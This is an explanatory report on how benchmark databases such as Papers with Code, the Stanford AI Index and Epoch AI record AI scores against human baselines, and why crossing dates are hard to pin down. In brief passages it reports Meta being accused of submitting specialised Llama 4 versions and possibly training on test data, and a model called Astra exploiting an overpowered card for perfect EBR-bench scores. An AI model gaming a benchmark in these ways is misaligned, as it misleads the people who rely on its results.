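On 24 or 25 July 2025, users began to see error messages instead of the site. In a forum post from that time, *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub*, cqsyf reports that the address led to the project's GitHub page on 26 July and that there had been no official notice. The address later led to a page of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Coursera reports that on 25 July Hugging Face's co-founder Julien Chaumond announced a partnership with Meta to replace the site.

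An old link to a leaderboard therefore no longer shows the data it was cited for. AI Impacts' study of ImageNet, for example, cites a chart on the site that its researchers opened on 19 October 2020. To check such a citation, a reader needs a copy of the data, and several copies from different dates exist.

| Copy | Date of the data | Use for checking an older citation |
|---|---|---|
| ITO, first version (Blagec and colleagues) | August 2021 | Oldest of the four, but with edited names for tasks and metrics |
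| Data for the benchmark study (Ott and colleagues) | 30 July 2022 | Shows what volunteers added in the following year, with further editing |
| Archive at Hugging Face | end of July 2025 | Close to the final state of the site |
| GitHub repository (Coursera) | last update on 8 September 2025 | The project's own copy, with no later entries |

Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has five files: papers, links between papers and code, methods, datasets and evaluation tables. The evaluation tables file has only about 2,250 rows, while CodeSOTA counts 9,327 leaderboards. Each row is probably a task, with its datasets and leaderboards nested inside it, as in the *sota extractor* format.

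CodeSOTA's totals are probably older than the archive's. They include 5,628 datasets and 79,817 links between papers and code, while the archive has about 15,000 datasets and 300,000 links. The final number of leaderboards may therefore have been higher than 9,327.

A reader can approximate an old leaderboard by taking the final data and deleting every row dated after the access date. The reconstruction is inexact because the documented fields record when a result appeared or was evaluated, not when a volunteer entered it. If someone added a missing 2016 record in 2023, the reconstructed leaderboard for October 2020 would include it, although no visitor could have seen it then. The reconstruction would also omit any row that was on the page in 2020 but later deleted.

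Comparing copies can help show when a record was added. If a record dated before October 2020 is in the final data but not in the August 2021 copy, a volunteer probably added it after the citation. If it is in both, it may still have been added between October 2020 and August 2021. A saved image of the web page from the right week, if one exists, would show whether the record was listed then. For checking a crossing date rather than finding out what an author saw, the final data is the better starting point because it includes later additions and corrections. The two decisive scores should then be checked in the original papers.

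The shutdown also ended the API, so software that fetched data through it now has to read the archived files instead. Ott and colleagues had advised benchmark designers to set up their leaderboards directly on Papers with Code. Anyone who followed that advice and kept no other copy now also depends on the archive.

### The 2026 relaunch

In 2026 Niels Rogge, who works on open-source software at Hugging Face and helps maintain its archive of the original site's data, announced a new Papers with Code on Hacker News. The new site's address is almost the same. AI agents read papers and build the leaderboards, and Rogge wrote that he was verifying the results himself for now. The site again has pages for tasks, methods and conferences. For coding benchmarks, it also reports the harness (the software that lets a model use tools), which can affect the score.

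At the time of the announcement, Rogge had processed only influential papers that he knew to be state of the art, such as those on the Qwen 3.5 language model and the image model DINOv3. This is a sensible way to show the current leaders quickly, but it leaves out most of the history. On many older tests, models of the mid-2020s already score far above beginner level, so a series that starts with them doesn't show when AI first passed that level. Rogge did not mention importing the old leaderboards, so a leaderboard on the new site may share a name with one on the old site without continuing it. Citations need to specify the site.

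Şahinuç and colleagues tested how accurately language models could extract every task, dataset, metric and best score from the 43 papers in SciLead. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found 55% of the complete results when given a fixed list of labels, and 56% of the results it produced were correct. It was worst at extracting scores. Of 58 wrong or missing scores examined, a third came from confusion with other tables, such as mistaking results on the development set (data for tuning a system) for results on the final test. Another 31% came from confusion with the appendix, and the model missed the rest.

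Those experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer agents probably do much better. But Rogge's announcement includes no error rate, and one person can check only a limited number of papers. When a score is close to human level, confusing development and test results could change the date when AI appears to have reached that level, even if the rest of the row is correct.

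## The Stanford AI Index: a yearly comparison with human baselines

The AI Index has compared AI with people since its first edition in 2017. The early editions listed tasks on which AI had reached human level, with the year it did so for each. The 2026 edition puts eleven benchmarks on one chart, with the human baseline at 100%. The Stanford University staff who compile the Index take scores from leaderboards, papers and company announcements rather than running tests. They have published an edition every year except 2020, and the ninth came out in April 2026.

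### The list of milestones

The first edition, summarised in Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), included a short list of areas where AI had moved towards or past human performance, and discussed why such comparisons are difficult. The AI Index (2018) has a section called "Human-Level Performance Milestones". The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) continues the list, which by then had 18 entries, from the board game Othello to detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease.

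The entries compare AI with very different people, and some with nobody:

| Entry and year | Comparison in the 2019 list |
|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | World champion Garry Kasparov |
| Speech recognition, 2017 | "Within close range" of human parity on one set of telephone calls |
| Ms. Pac-Man, 2017 | The game's maximum score of 999,900, with no human score |
| Dota 2 (a team video game), 2018 | Amateur teams; the system lost to professionals |
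| Prostate cancer grading, 2018 | 70% accuracy, against an average of 61% for general pathologists |
| Protein structure prediction, 2018 | Earlier methods, with no human score |

"Human level" therefore means an amateur's level in one row and a world champion's in another. The choice of baseline matters even within a single profession. In the prostate entry, ten high-performing pathologists graded every sample, and the system was more accurate than eight of them, so it had passed the average pathologist but not the best.

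The years are also imprecise. The Othello entry gives the year 1980 but describes victories in 1989, over the highest-ranked American player, and in 1997, over the world champion. The ImageNet entry gives the year 2016, but the ImageNet page in the same edition dates the first method to surpass human performance to 2015.

The list gives only one date per task, so it can't provide a traversal time, and it leaves out tasks on which AI had not yet caught up. In their closing questions, the editors noted that many measures of progress exist because developers can already partly solve the task, so it is unclear how to measure areas without progress. They also warned readers not to over-interpret the milestones, since success on one task doesn't show whether a system can do others.

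### Sources of the scores

The AI Index of 2019 links to Papers with Code leaderboards for several of its vision benchmarks. The link for image generation on CIFAR-10 mistakenly leads to a leaderboard for image classification on CIFAR-100. Papers with Code has since closed, so anyone checking the charts has to rely on the spreadsheets that the editors shared alongside the charts. The language benchmarks mostly link to official leaderboards. The chapter doesn't link to the EFF notebook.

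By 2026 the performance chapter lists neither database in its works cited. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the sources as leaderboards, public repositories, and companies' papers, blog posts and product releases. Epoch AI now supplies some of the data, including the GPQA Diamond scores, so the Index can't independently confirm Epoch AI's GPQA series.

The editors also assume that the results companies report are accurate, so a developer's inflated score can become the best score of the year.

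### Which benchmarks came and went

Four of the eleven benchmarks in the 2026 chart also appear in the 2019 edition. The table gives Stanford HAI's description of how the best models compared with the human baseline. Stanford HAI groups GPQA Diamond, MMMU and AIME as benchmarks on which models have "reached or approached" human level since the previous edition.

| Benchmark | Task | In the 2019 edition | Position in the 2026 edition |
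|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | Labelling photographs | Yes | At or above baseline |
| VQA | Answering questions about images | Yes | No comment |
| SuperGLUE | A group of English-language tasks | Yes | At or above baseline |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | Yes | No comment |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | No | At or above baseline |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | No | No comment |
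| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level science questions | No | Reached or approached |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | No | Reached or approached |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | No | Reached or approached |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | No | Below baseline |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software problems | No | Below baseline |

The 2019 edition also covered GLUE and the first version of SQuAD, neither of which is in the 2026 chart. Systems improved so quickly on both benchmarks that their designers built harder versions, SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 added more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that look answerable.

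GLUE came out in May 2018, and according to the AI Index of 2019, systems passed the score of non-expert people in June 2019. The report describes SuperGLUE as a response to that success but dates its launch to May 2019, a month before it happened, so at least one of the dates or the explanation is slightly wrong. Within five months of the launch, Google's T5 model had scored 88.9 on SuperGLUE, and by the time of the AI Index (2021), some systems had reached human level on it too.

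Each replacement benchmark starts a new series of records, since a score of 80 on GLUE is not equivalent to the same score on SuperGLUE. The 2021 edition added reasoning measures that allow the benchmark to change over time, but the 2026 chart keeps each benchmark separate.

Some human baselines differ within a single edition. The 2019 edition gives the SuperGLUE baseline as 89.9 in the main text and 89.8 in a highlighted summary on the same page. The 2026 edition gives human accuracy on ClockBench, a test of reading clocks, as 90.1% in the text and 90.7% on the chart. The main ImageNet chart also changed metrics, from top-1 accuracy in 2019, with top-5 in the appendix, to top-5 in 2026. The 2019 edition also notes that the human figure for ImageNet came from one person.

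The 2026 chart has no values beside its lines, so readers have to compare the spreadsheets behind successive editions to check whether the team has revised the score for a year such as 2017.

### How the 2026 chart scales scores

The eleven benchmarks use different kinds of scores, so the Index team divides each one by the human baseline for the same task:

scaled score = 100 × (best score of the year ÷ human baseline)

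The chart shows scaled scores from 2012 to 2025 on an axis from 0% to 120%. Most lines start after 2012 because their benchmarks did not exist yet. A score of 105% means that year's best model scored 5% above the human baseline.

Scaling by itself doesn't change when a system crosses the human level, because the ratio is 100% exactly when the two scores are equal. But it distorts how far ahead or behind the system is. If people score 90% and a model scores 95%, the scaled score is 95 ÷ 90, or 105.6%, and the model makes half as many errors as people do (five per hundred questions instead of ten). On a harder test where people score 50%, a model gets the same scaled score by scoring 52.8%, which is 47.2 errors per hundred instead of 50, a reduction of less than 6%.

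The Index's own figures show the same effect. The ImageNet row below uses the 2019 edition's figures for 2016, and the other rows use figures from Stanford HAI's 2026 chapter. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Benchmark | Best AI score | Human score | Scaled score | AI errors per 100 human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, top-5 | over 97% | about 95% | over 102% | under 60 |
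| LongBench v2 (questions on long texts) | 57.7% | 53.7% | 107.4% | 91 |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.0% | 81.2% | 114.5% | 37 |
| Video-MMMU (learning from videos) | 66.0% | 74.4% | 88.7% | 133 |
| ClockBench (reading clocks) | 50.6% | 90.1% | 56.2% | 499 |

LongBench v2 has a higher scaled score than ImageNet, although the model tested on it still gets more than 40% of questions wrong and eliminates far fewer of the human errors than the ImageNet model does. Its scaled score is higher partly because the human experts had only 15 minutes per question, which kept their score low. The chart shows eleven benchmarks, which Stanford HAI describes as a selection, and leaves out LongBench v2, Video-MMMU and ClockBench. ClockBench's line would have been far below the others.

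The highest possible scaled score also differs between benchmarks. A perfect score gives 111% when the human baseline is 90%, but 123% when it is 81.2%, as on GPQA Diamond. A line that levels off a few points above 100% may therefore reflect the benchmark's maximum score rather than a halt in AI progress.

Guessing can inflate scores at the lower end. GPQA questions have four options, so a program that picks at random gets about 25%, which the formula converts to 31% of the human baseline. Random guessing doesn't give a program a similar score on OSWorld, which requires it to operate a computer. Accuracy on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 points of human performance, and the 12% score is about 17% of the human baseline. The chart would therefore place a random guesser on GPQA above a system that completed roughly 12% of the real tasks on OSWorld.

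A researcher can remove the effect of guessing by subtracting the chance score c from both the model's score s and the human score h:

adjusted score = 100 × (s − c) ÷ (h − c)

With c = 25%, a random guesser scores 0% on GPQA Diamond and the best model of 2025 scores 121%. A model that matches people still scores 100%, so the adjustment doesn't change the date when models reached the human baseline. It does change the distances between scores, which matters to anyone using the chart to estimate how quickly a system moved through the human range.

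### What one value a year does to a crossing date

The chart has one value per benchmark per year, so it can show the year in which AI passed the human baseline but not the date. Suppose the best scaled score was 95% in 2023 and 105% in 2024. The best system of 2023 was still below the 100% baseline, so the crossing came in 2024 and could have happened on any day of that year. A straight line between the two points reaches 100% halfway, and a reader who takes each point as the start of its year would wrongly date the crossing to July 2023.

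The year in which a model first exceeded the human baseline on GPQA Diamond also depends on how the model is dated. Stanford HAI writes that OpenAI's o3 was the first to do so, with 87.7% in late 2024, but a leaderboard elsewhere in the chapter lists a version of o3 dated 16 April 2025. The chart would show the crossing in 2024 if it used the announcement date and in 2025 if it used that version's date, although the two are only a few months apart.

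Each yearly value is the best score from that year, which can be lower than the previous year's if developers stop testing their strongest models on an old benchmark. A researcher who wants the SOTA history has to carry the earlier record forward.

Small differences in the human baseline matter most when scores rise slowly. If the best score rises by g points a year, then raising the baseline by d points delays the crossing by

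delay = d ÷ g years

If AI scores rise by one point a year, a human baseline that is five points higher delays the date when AI passes it by five years. At that rate, the 0.1-point difference between the two SuperGLUE baselines would move the date by about five weeks. The baseline matters much less when progress is fast. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,700 very difficult academic questions, the best score rose by about 30 points between 2024 and 2025, so raising the baseline by one point would delay the date by about 12 days.

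Progress often slows as scores approach the maximum, so the date when AI reaches an expert baseline tends to be more sensitive to errors in the baseline than the date when it reaches a beginner baseline. An error in the expert score can change the estimated time AI takes to go from beginner to expert level by years, while an equal error in the beginner score changes it by weeks.

### The "100%" on SWE-bench Verified

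SWE-bench gives a model the code of a software project and a description of a real problem reported on GitHub. The model has to change the code to fix the problem. SWE-bench Verified is a smaller set of these problems that people have checked.

In the 2026 edition's performance chapter, Stanford HAI writes that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. The chapter's timeline of model releases gives much lower scores for 2025: about 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, just over 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and about 76% for GPT-5.1 in November. Even in February 2026, the best score on the benchmark's official leaderboard was 76.8%.

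These numbers are consistent only if "close to 100%" is a scaled score, meaning that the best model came close to the human baseline. The sentence is in the discussion of the scaled chart, right after a statement that models are still below the baseline on this benchmark. The main findings at the front of Stanford HAI's full report confirm this reading with the phrase "near 100% of meeting the human baseline".

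The report is much less clear about what that baseline was. The chart's footnote repeats the scaling formula but gives no human scores, and the appendix for the chapter lists only the sources of the AI scores. A reader can estimate the baseline by turning the formula around:

human baseline = best score ÷ (scaled score ÷ 100)

If the best score was 77.2% and "close to 100%" means 95% to 99%, the baseline was between 78% and 81%. If the team used a higher score from another developer, the baseline would be proportionally higher. On the same baseline, the 60% for 2024 corresponds to a raw score of about 47% to 49%. The raw score would then have risen by about 30 points in a year rather than 40, which is still very fast.

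The problems in SWE-bench come from real projects, and the developers who had already fixed them would score 100% by definition. Against that baseline, the best model of 2025 would be at 77%. The human baseline of about 80% must therefore describe other people, perhaps working on unfamiliar code or with limited time, or be an estimate. Without knowing which, nobody can say what level of skill the models had nearly reached.

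The result also depends on which AI score is used. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 77.2% in the timeline but 71.4% on the leaderboard, where every model uses the same agent software. Against a human baseline of 80%, those scores are 97% and 89% of human level, and the second is harder to describe as close to 100%.

Summaries of the finding left out the words "human baseline". Stanford HAI's web summary, *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), has only "from 60% to near 100% in a single year". The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns, and declining public trust* (2026) reported a jump from 60 to nearly 100 percent on the benchmark. *The Stanford AI Index 2026 and Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post for software teams, dropped "near" as well and put "SWE-bench at 100%" in its title.

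The shorter versions turned a ratio just below human level into a perfect score on the test, although the models in the timeline were still failing almost a quarter of the tasks. Their readers could reasonably conclude that the benchmark was finished in 2025, or that AI had passed human programmers on it, but the full chapter supports neither conclusion. There is also a separate question of whether the benchmark is a good test of programming, and Epoch AI rated it as flawed in September 2026.

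MMMU has a similar problem. In its main findings, Stanford HAI lists multimodal reasoning among the areas where several models "meet or exceed" the human baseline, but the chapter's MMMU chart shows the best model at 88.2% in February 2026 and the best human expert at 88.6%. The claim is right only if the team used a lower human figure for the scaled chart, or if being 0.4 points short counts as meeting the baseline.

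### The Index's own warnings

The 2026 performance chapter has a section on problems with benchmarks, and its warnings also apply to the Index's own chart. One problem is saturation, when scores are too high to separate the best systems. Stanford HAI writes that harder tests often stay useful for only a few years, and in its summary of the chapter that some saturate within months. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question instead of four, the top 15 models were within just over four points of each other in early 2026.

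Saturation limits the level of human performance a benchmark can measure. If systems and experts both score about 95%, the remaining questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answers, and a more demanding expert baseline could be only a few points higher. The date when AI systems passed that baseline would then depend on a handful of questions.

Stanford HAI also warns about contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. It cites Llama 4, Meta's 2025 model. Critics accused Meta of using specialised versions to improve its leaderboard position, and possibly of training on test data, which the company disputed. Like any inflated record, a contaminated score can make the date when AI crossed the human baseline seem earlier than it was.

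The chapter also reports audits of widely used benchmarks, which found that many had poor documentation, no measure of statistical significance and no scripts for repeating the results. Without a measure of significance, a reader can't tell whether a model that scored one point above the human baseline was better or scored higher by chance.

The most striking warning concerns invalid questions. Stanford HAI reports that a review by Stanford researchers found them in nine benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%:

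| Benchmark | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| MMLU, mathematics | 2% |
| OpenBookQA | 2% |
| MMLU, clinical | 6% |
| MMLU, medical | 6% |
| AIR-Bench | 9% |
| MedQA | 23% |
| ThaiExam | 26% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 31% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 42% |

However, the chart with these numbers labels its axis "Precision@50", which in searches normally means the share of the 50 highest-ranked results that are correct. The review came with a method that looks for unusual patterns in models' answers and flags suspicious questions for experts to check. If the label has its usual meaning, 42% for GSM8K would mean that experts confirmed that 21 of the 50 most suspicious questions were faulty, not that 42% of the benchmark's thousands of questions are.

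The label doesn't fit perfectly either, because a share of 50 questions is always a multiple of 2% and three of the rates (9%, 23% and 31%) are odd. They may be averages over several lists of 50. Readers would need to check the original study to confirm that 42% is the error rate of GSM8K.

Of the nine, only the MMLU subsets belong to a benchmark in the scaled chart, and their rates run from 2% to 31%. If 6% of a benchmark's questions had wrong answers in the key, a system that answered everything correctly would score 94%. People who knew the subject would lose points on the same questions, so part of the error would cancel out in the scaled score. It would not cancel for a model that had learned the wrong answers from contaminated training data, which could score above the experts by repeating the mistakes.

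## Epoch AI: a database that runs its own tests

Stanford HAI assumes that companies' scores are accurate, whereas Epoch AI set up its hub in November 2024 partly to check them. Epoch AI pointed out at launch that the AI community often relies on companies' claims about their own models, and offered standardised tests as an independent assessment.

The hub opened with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, which contains the hardest questions from a set of high-school competition problems. Epoch AI chose them because they were convenient to run, researchers already used them often, and the best models were not yet close to the maximum score. It later added harder tests, including SWE-bench Verified and its own benchmark FrontierMath, which has several hundred unpublished problems written by mathematicians. FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level,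 and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

Since an overhaul in February 2025, the hub has stored the prompt, the model's answer and the score for each question, as well as the average score. Epoch AI also released a programming library with an example script that tracks the best model on a benchmark over time. Readers of the EFF notebook often have to pick out this history row by row.

Epoch does not run every test itself. For benchmarks that would be too expensive to run, it copies scores from outside leaderboards and links to the source of each one. On the leaderboard for EnigmaEval, a set of puzzles from Scale AI, entries for the same model at different settings differ only in name, so Epoch has to judge which model version each name refers to. A wrong match could give a score the wrong release date.

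The mix of sources is clearest in the list of benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines each model's results into one number. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index covered 59 benchmarks and 264 models by September 2026. The counts below are tallies of that list.

| Source of the scores | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified |
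| Outside leaderboards | 32 | OSWorld, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI-1 |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, SuperGLUE, GSM8K |

The total counts the old and new versions of FrontierMath separately. Most benchmarks in the last row are older, so the early part of the index depends heavily on developers' own figures. Epoch acknowledges that developers may report only their best results, and uses its own runs and independent leaderboards to reduce this bias.

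### How Epoch makes a score

For GPQA Diamond, an internal score takes six steps:

1. Epoch picks an exact model version, such as "gpt-4-0613". It uses the chat version, which the developer has trained to follow instructions, rather than the base model.
2. It asks the model to reason before answering, without showing it any worked examples. It leaves the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) empty and keeps the developer's default temperature.
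3. The questions go through Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK government, which also marks the answers.
4. Epoch repeats the whole test, 16 times for most models.
5. It calculates the mean score and its standard error, a measure of how far the mean is likely to be from the model's true average.
6. It publishes a log with every answer, how the software marked it and how much text the model processed.

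A model gets no points for a correct answer unless it writes it in the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from random guessing. The rule affects weak models most, so it could make AI seem to reach a low human level later than it did.

Anthropic reported 65% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA, while Epoch measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because Anthropic's figure is outside the range of two standard errors either side of Epoch's mean (49% to 61%), which usually contains the true average. If the human level were 62%, AI would have passed it in October 2024 by Anthropic's figure and later by Epoch's. If it were 57%, Epoch's measurement would be too imprecise to show whether the model had passed it. The choice of human level is open, because GPQA has more than one published human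 score.

Readers can check most of this in the logs, after passing a test that blocks bots from collecting the questions for training data. But the logs for MATH Level 5 are closed because of copyright discussions, and those for FrontierMath cover only ten public questions.

Technical failures can also lower a score considerably on a short test. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4 on Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, 8 of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that the software generally marked such problems as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. In the extreme case where it would have solved all eight affected problems, its score would have been 19%.

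### Models missing from the record

Epoch can test only models it can access, so its own runs don't include PaLM or Gopher, two large language models that their developers used only internally. A SOTA history built from those runs would omit such a model even if it had held the record.

Epoch's index starts in 2023 because earlier models had too few scores. It therefore doesn't cover the period when AI first reached human level on some benchmarks. For instance, the index includes SuperGLUE scores, but systems had already reached human level on that benchmark by the AI Index's 2021 edition. Epoch's index also leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

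These limits matter less for recent, difficult benchmarks. Epoch can often add a new model's results on the day of its release, and it also tests older and smaller models, which helps fill in the lower part of the human range.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch's index gets around saturation by linking tests through models that took more than one. Suppose model A scores 90% on an easy test and 30% on a hard one, while model B takes only the hard test and scores 60%. B would probably have beaten A on the easy test as well, so the index can place both models on the same scale.

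Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a statistical model. Each AI model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty and another, the slope, for how quickly scores rise as capability increases:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model two units above should score 98%. Beyond that point the benchmark is saturated, and even a large improvement in capability adds almost nothing to the score.

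A computer program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Before the fit, Epoch rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and it uses each model's best score across settings such as the amount of reasoning.

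The numbers on the resulting scale are arbitrary, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores are meaningful only for comparing models, and a gain from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

This scale is fitted only to AI scores, so it has no equivalent of the 100% line that represents human performance on Stanford HAI's scaled chart. A score of 150 means only that a model is level with GPT-5.

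A researcher could try to place people on the scale by rearranging the formula and entering a human score s from one benchmark:

capability = difficulty + ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ slope

The method assumes that one number is enough to describe a test-taker, so each benchmark could give a different result for the same people. This assumption is only roughly true even of AI models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an image-based test. People's strengths probably differ more from those of AI models than the models' strengths differ from each other. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, an outside project, has nevertheless added human levels to a version of the scale.

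Ho and colleagues also linked capability to the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that it can complete at a given success rate. Capability predicted time horizons fairly well, explaining 85% of the variation in their logarithm. But a time horizon doesn't provide a beginner's or an expert's score.

Dates taken from the index can also become outdated. Epoch refits all the values together when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift even if nobody has tested it again. The first model to pass 140 in one version of the index may be a point below 140 in the next.

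### The FrontierMath contest for human teams

Epoch has measured human performance directly for a few of its benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the best-documented case, a 2025 contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 40 people took part. Some were undergraduates with strong competition records, and others were specialists who had a graduate degree or were working towards one. They worked in eight teams of four or five and had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside their team.

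Seven of the problems were general ones that a very good undergraduate could attempt. The other 16 were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, chosen to suit the participants' knowledge. Epoch wanted to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge, in which AI already had a large advantage. It offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and paid the other participants $150 each.

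The teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini model, with a medium amount of reasoning, solved five problems (22%). Between them, the teams solved eight different problems (35%), including all five that o4-mini solved.

Epoch then tried to estimate a baseline for the full benchmark, which has a smaller share of the hardest problems. Tier 3 made up 70% of the contest problems, compared with 40% of all problems in Tiers 1 to 3. Epoch calculated the teams' results in each tier and weighted them by that tier's share of the full benchmark.

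| Method | Human teams | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Average team, contest problems | 19% | 22% |
| Any team, contest problems | 35% | 22% |
| Average team, weighted | about 30% | about 37% |
| Any team, weighted | 52% | about 37% |

The last column shows a problem with the weighting. On the full benchmark, o4-mini scored 19%, about half of its weighted estimate. The contest's easier problems may have been easier than usual for their tiers. The contest also had only three Tier 2 problems, which make up 40% of the weighted score, so each one is worth about 13 points. If the weighting overstated the human results by the same factor, their range of 30% to 52% would fall to between 15% and 27%.

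Other features of the contest probably made the human score too low. None of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields. Each team of five had 22.5 person-hours, slightly less than one per problem, although a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Counting every problem that at least one team solved makes up for the missing specialists, but it gives people up to eight attempts at a problem, while o4-mini had one.

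The post called a baseline of 30% to 50% the most informative and said AI would probably pass it by the end of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 38% on Tiers 1 to 3, within that range. Both ends of the range describe the same people, as Shannon's two figures for English text do, so they can't serve as beginner and expert levels.

### A board game with an expert baseline

The other human baseline is for EBR-bench, in which AI systems play the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly and can take notes between games. When Epoch AI published its first results in July 2026, an expert's baseline was 20 points out of 21. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored far below that and did not improve over 30 games.

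After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best models scored above the median human on EBR-bench on average and occasionally matched top players. EBR-bench therefore compares models with two levels of human performance, which few benchmarks in these databases do.

Epoch has already changed the rules, however, to ban one overpowered card. Astra had exploited it to get a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to a summary of a 7 October update on Epoch AI's page for researcher Benjamin Ou. Perfect scores on most attempts would put Astra past the expert under the old rules, but that is little evidence of when AI reached the same level under the new ones. If the expert also relied on the card, Epoch would need to remeasure the baseline of 20 too.

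### Corrections to FrontierMath

Epoch's most extensive revision was to FrontierMath. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, a notice dated 11 May 2026 announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the time people had checked the flags, the share was higher. On 12 June, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes:

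| Part | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board while the ranking of the models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Researchers can therefore still use the old results to see which model is best, but not to determine when a model reached a particular score.

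A simple formula shows why. Suppose a share e of the problems have wrong answers in the key, so that nobody gets a point for solving them, and that these problems are otherwise no harder than the rest. Then

recorded score = true score × (1 − e)

Epoch puts the error rate for the old Tiers 1 to 3 at 43%. At that rate, a model needed a true score of 35% to record 20% and a true score of 88% to record 50%, so the old data measure how long AI took to improve from 35% to 88%. Correcting the answer key moves the dates when AI reached 20% and 50% earlier, but usually moves the 50% date more because the gap between true and recorded scores is larger there. If progress was steady, the time between the two dates would shrink.

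That calculation leaves the human baselines unchanged. If people also took the faulty test, correcting only the AI scores makes AI seem to have passed them earlier than it did.

The MIT contest took place before the correction. If 43% of its 23 problems were faulty, only about 13 were sound, and the teams together would have solved eight of 13, or 62% instead of 35%. This estimate is rough because the contest's share of faulty problems could have been quite different. Even so, comparing Fable 5's 87% on the new version with the human range of 30% to 52% overstates the model's lead.

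Epoch had already made smaller changes to the old version. In November 2025, it let models process ten times as much text per problem because they were increasingly reaching the limit. It re-ran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In a SOTA history that combines the two sets of results, early models are therefore tested under a stricter limit, which can delay the lower crossing and make the traversal time too short.

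Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems while testing GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. One was in the grading software, so Epoch could regrade stored answers without re-running the models. The other was in the problem's wording, and Epoch re-ran that problem only for models that had scored more than 10%. According to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, two versions of GPT-5.2 gained credit for both problems, and three other models, including GPT-5 Pro, gained credit for one. Each problem was worth about 2 points, which could change which model first passed a human level.

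FrontierMath also has a conflict of interest that affects how much people trust its records. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has seen the questions and answers for all but 50. If OpenAI's models had learned from those answers, they should do worse on the problems that OpenAI hasn't seen. But on Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro did better on the unseen problems, solving 50% of them compared with 18% of the others.

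### The "Flawed" rating of SWE-bench Verified

Epoch changed how it tests models on SWE-bench Verified before it changed its opinion of the benchmark. Its tests use 484 of the 500 tasks because the others don't run reliably on its computers. In February 2026 it upgraded the software that lets models edit and run code, raised the limits on how much text they could process, and tested key models again. Scores improved significantly, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, and the default chart now shows only results from the new setup. Readers who used the old chart to date when AI passed a human baseline may not find the same scores on the new one.

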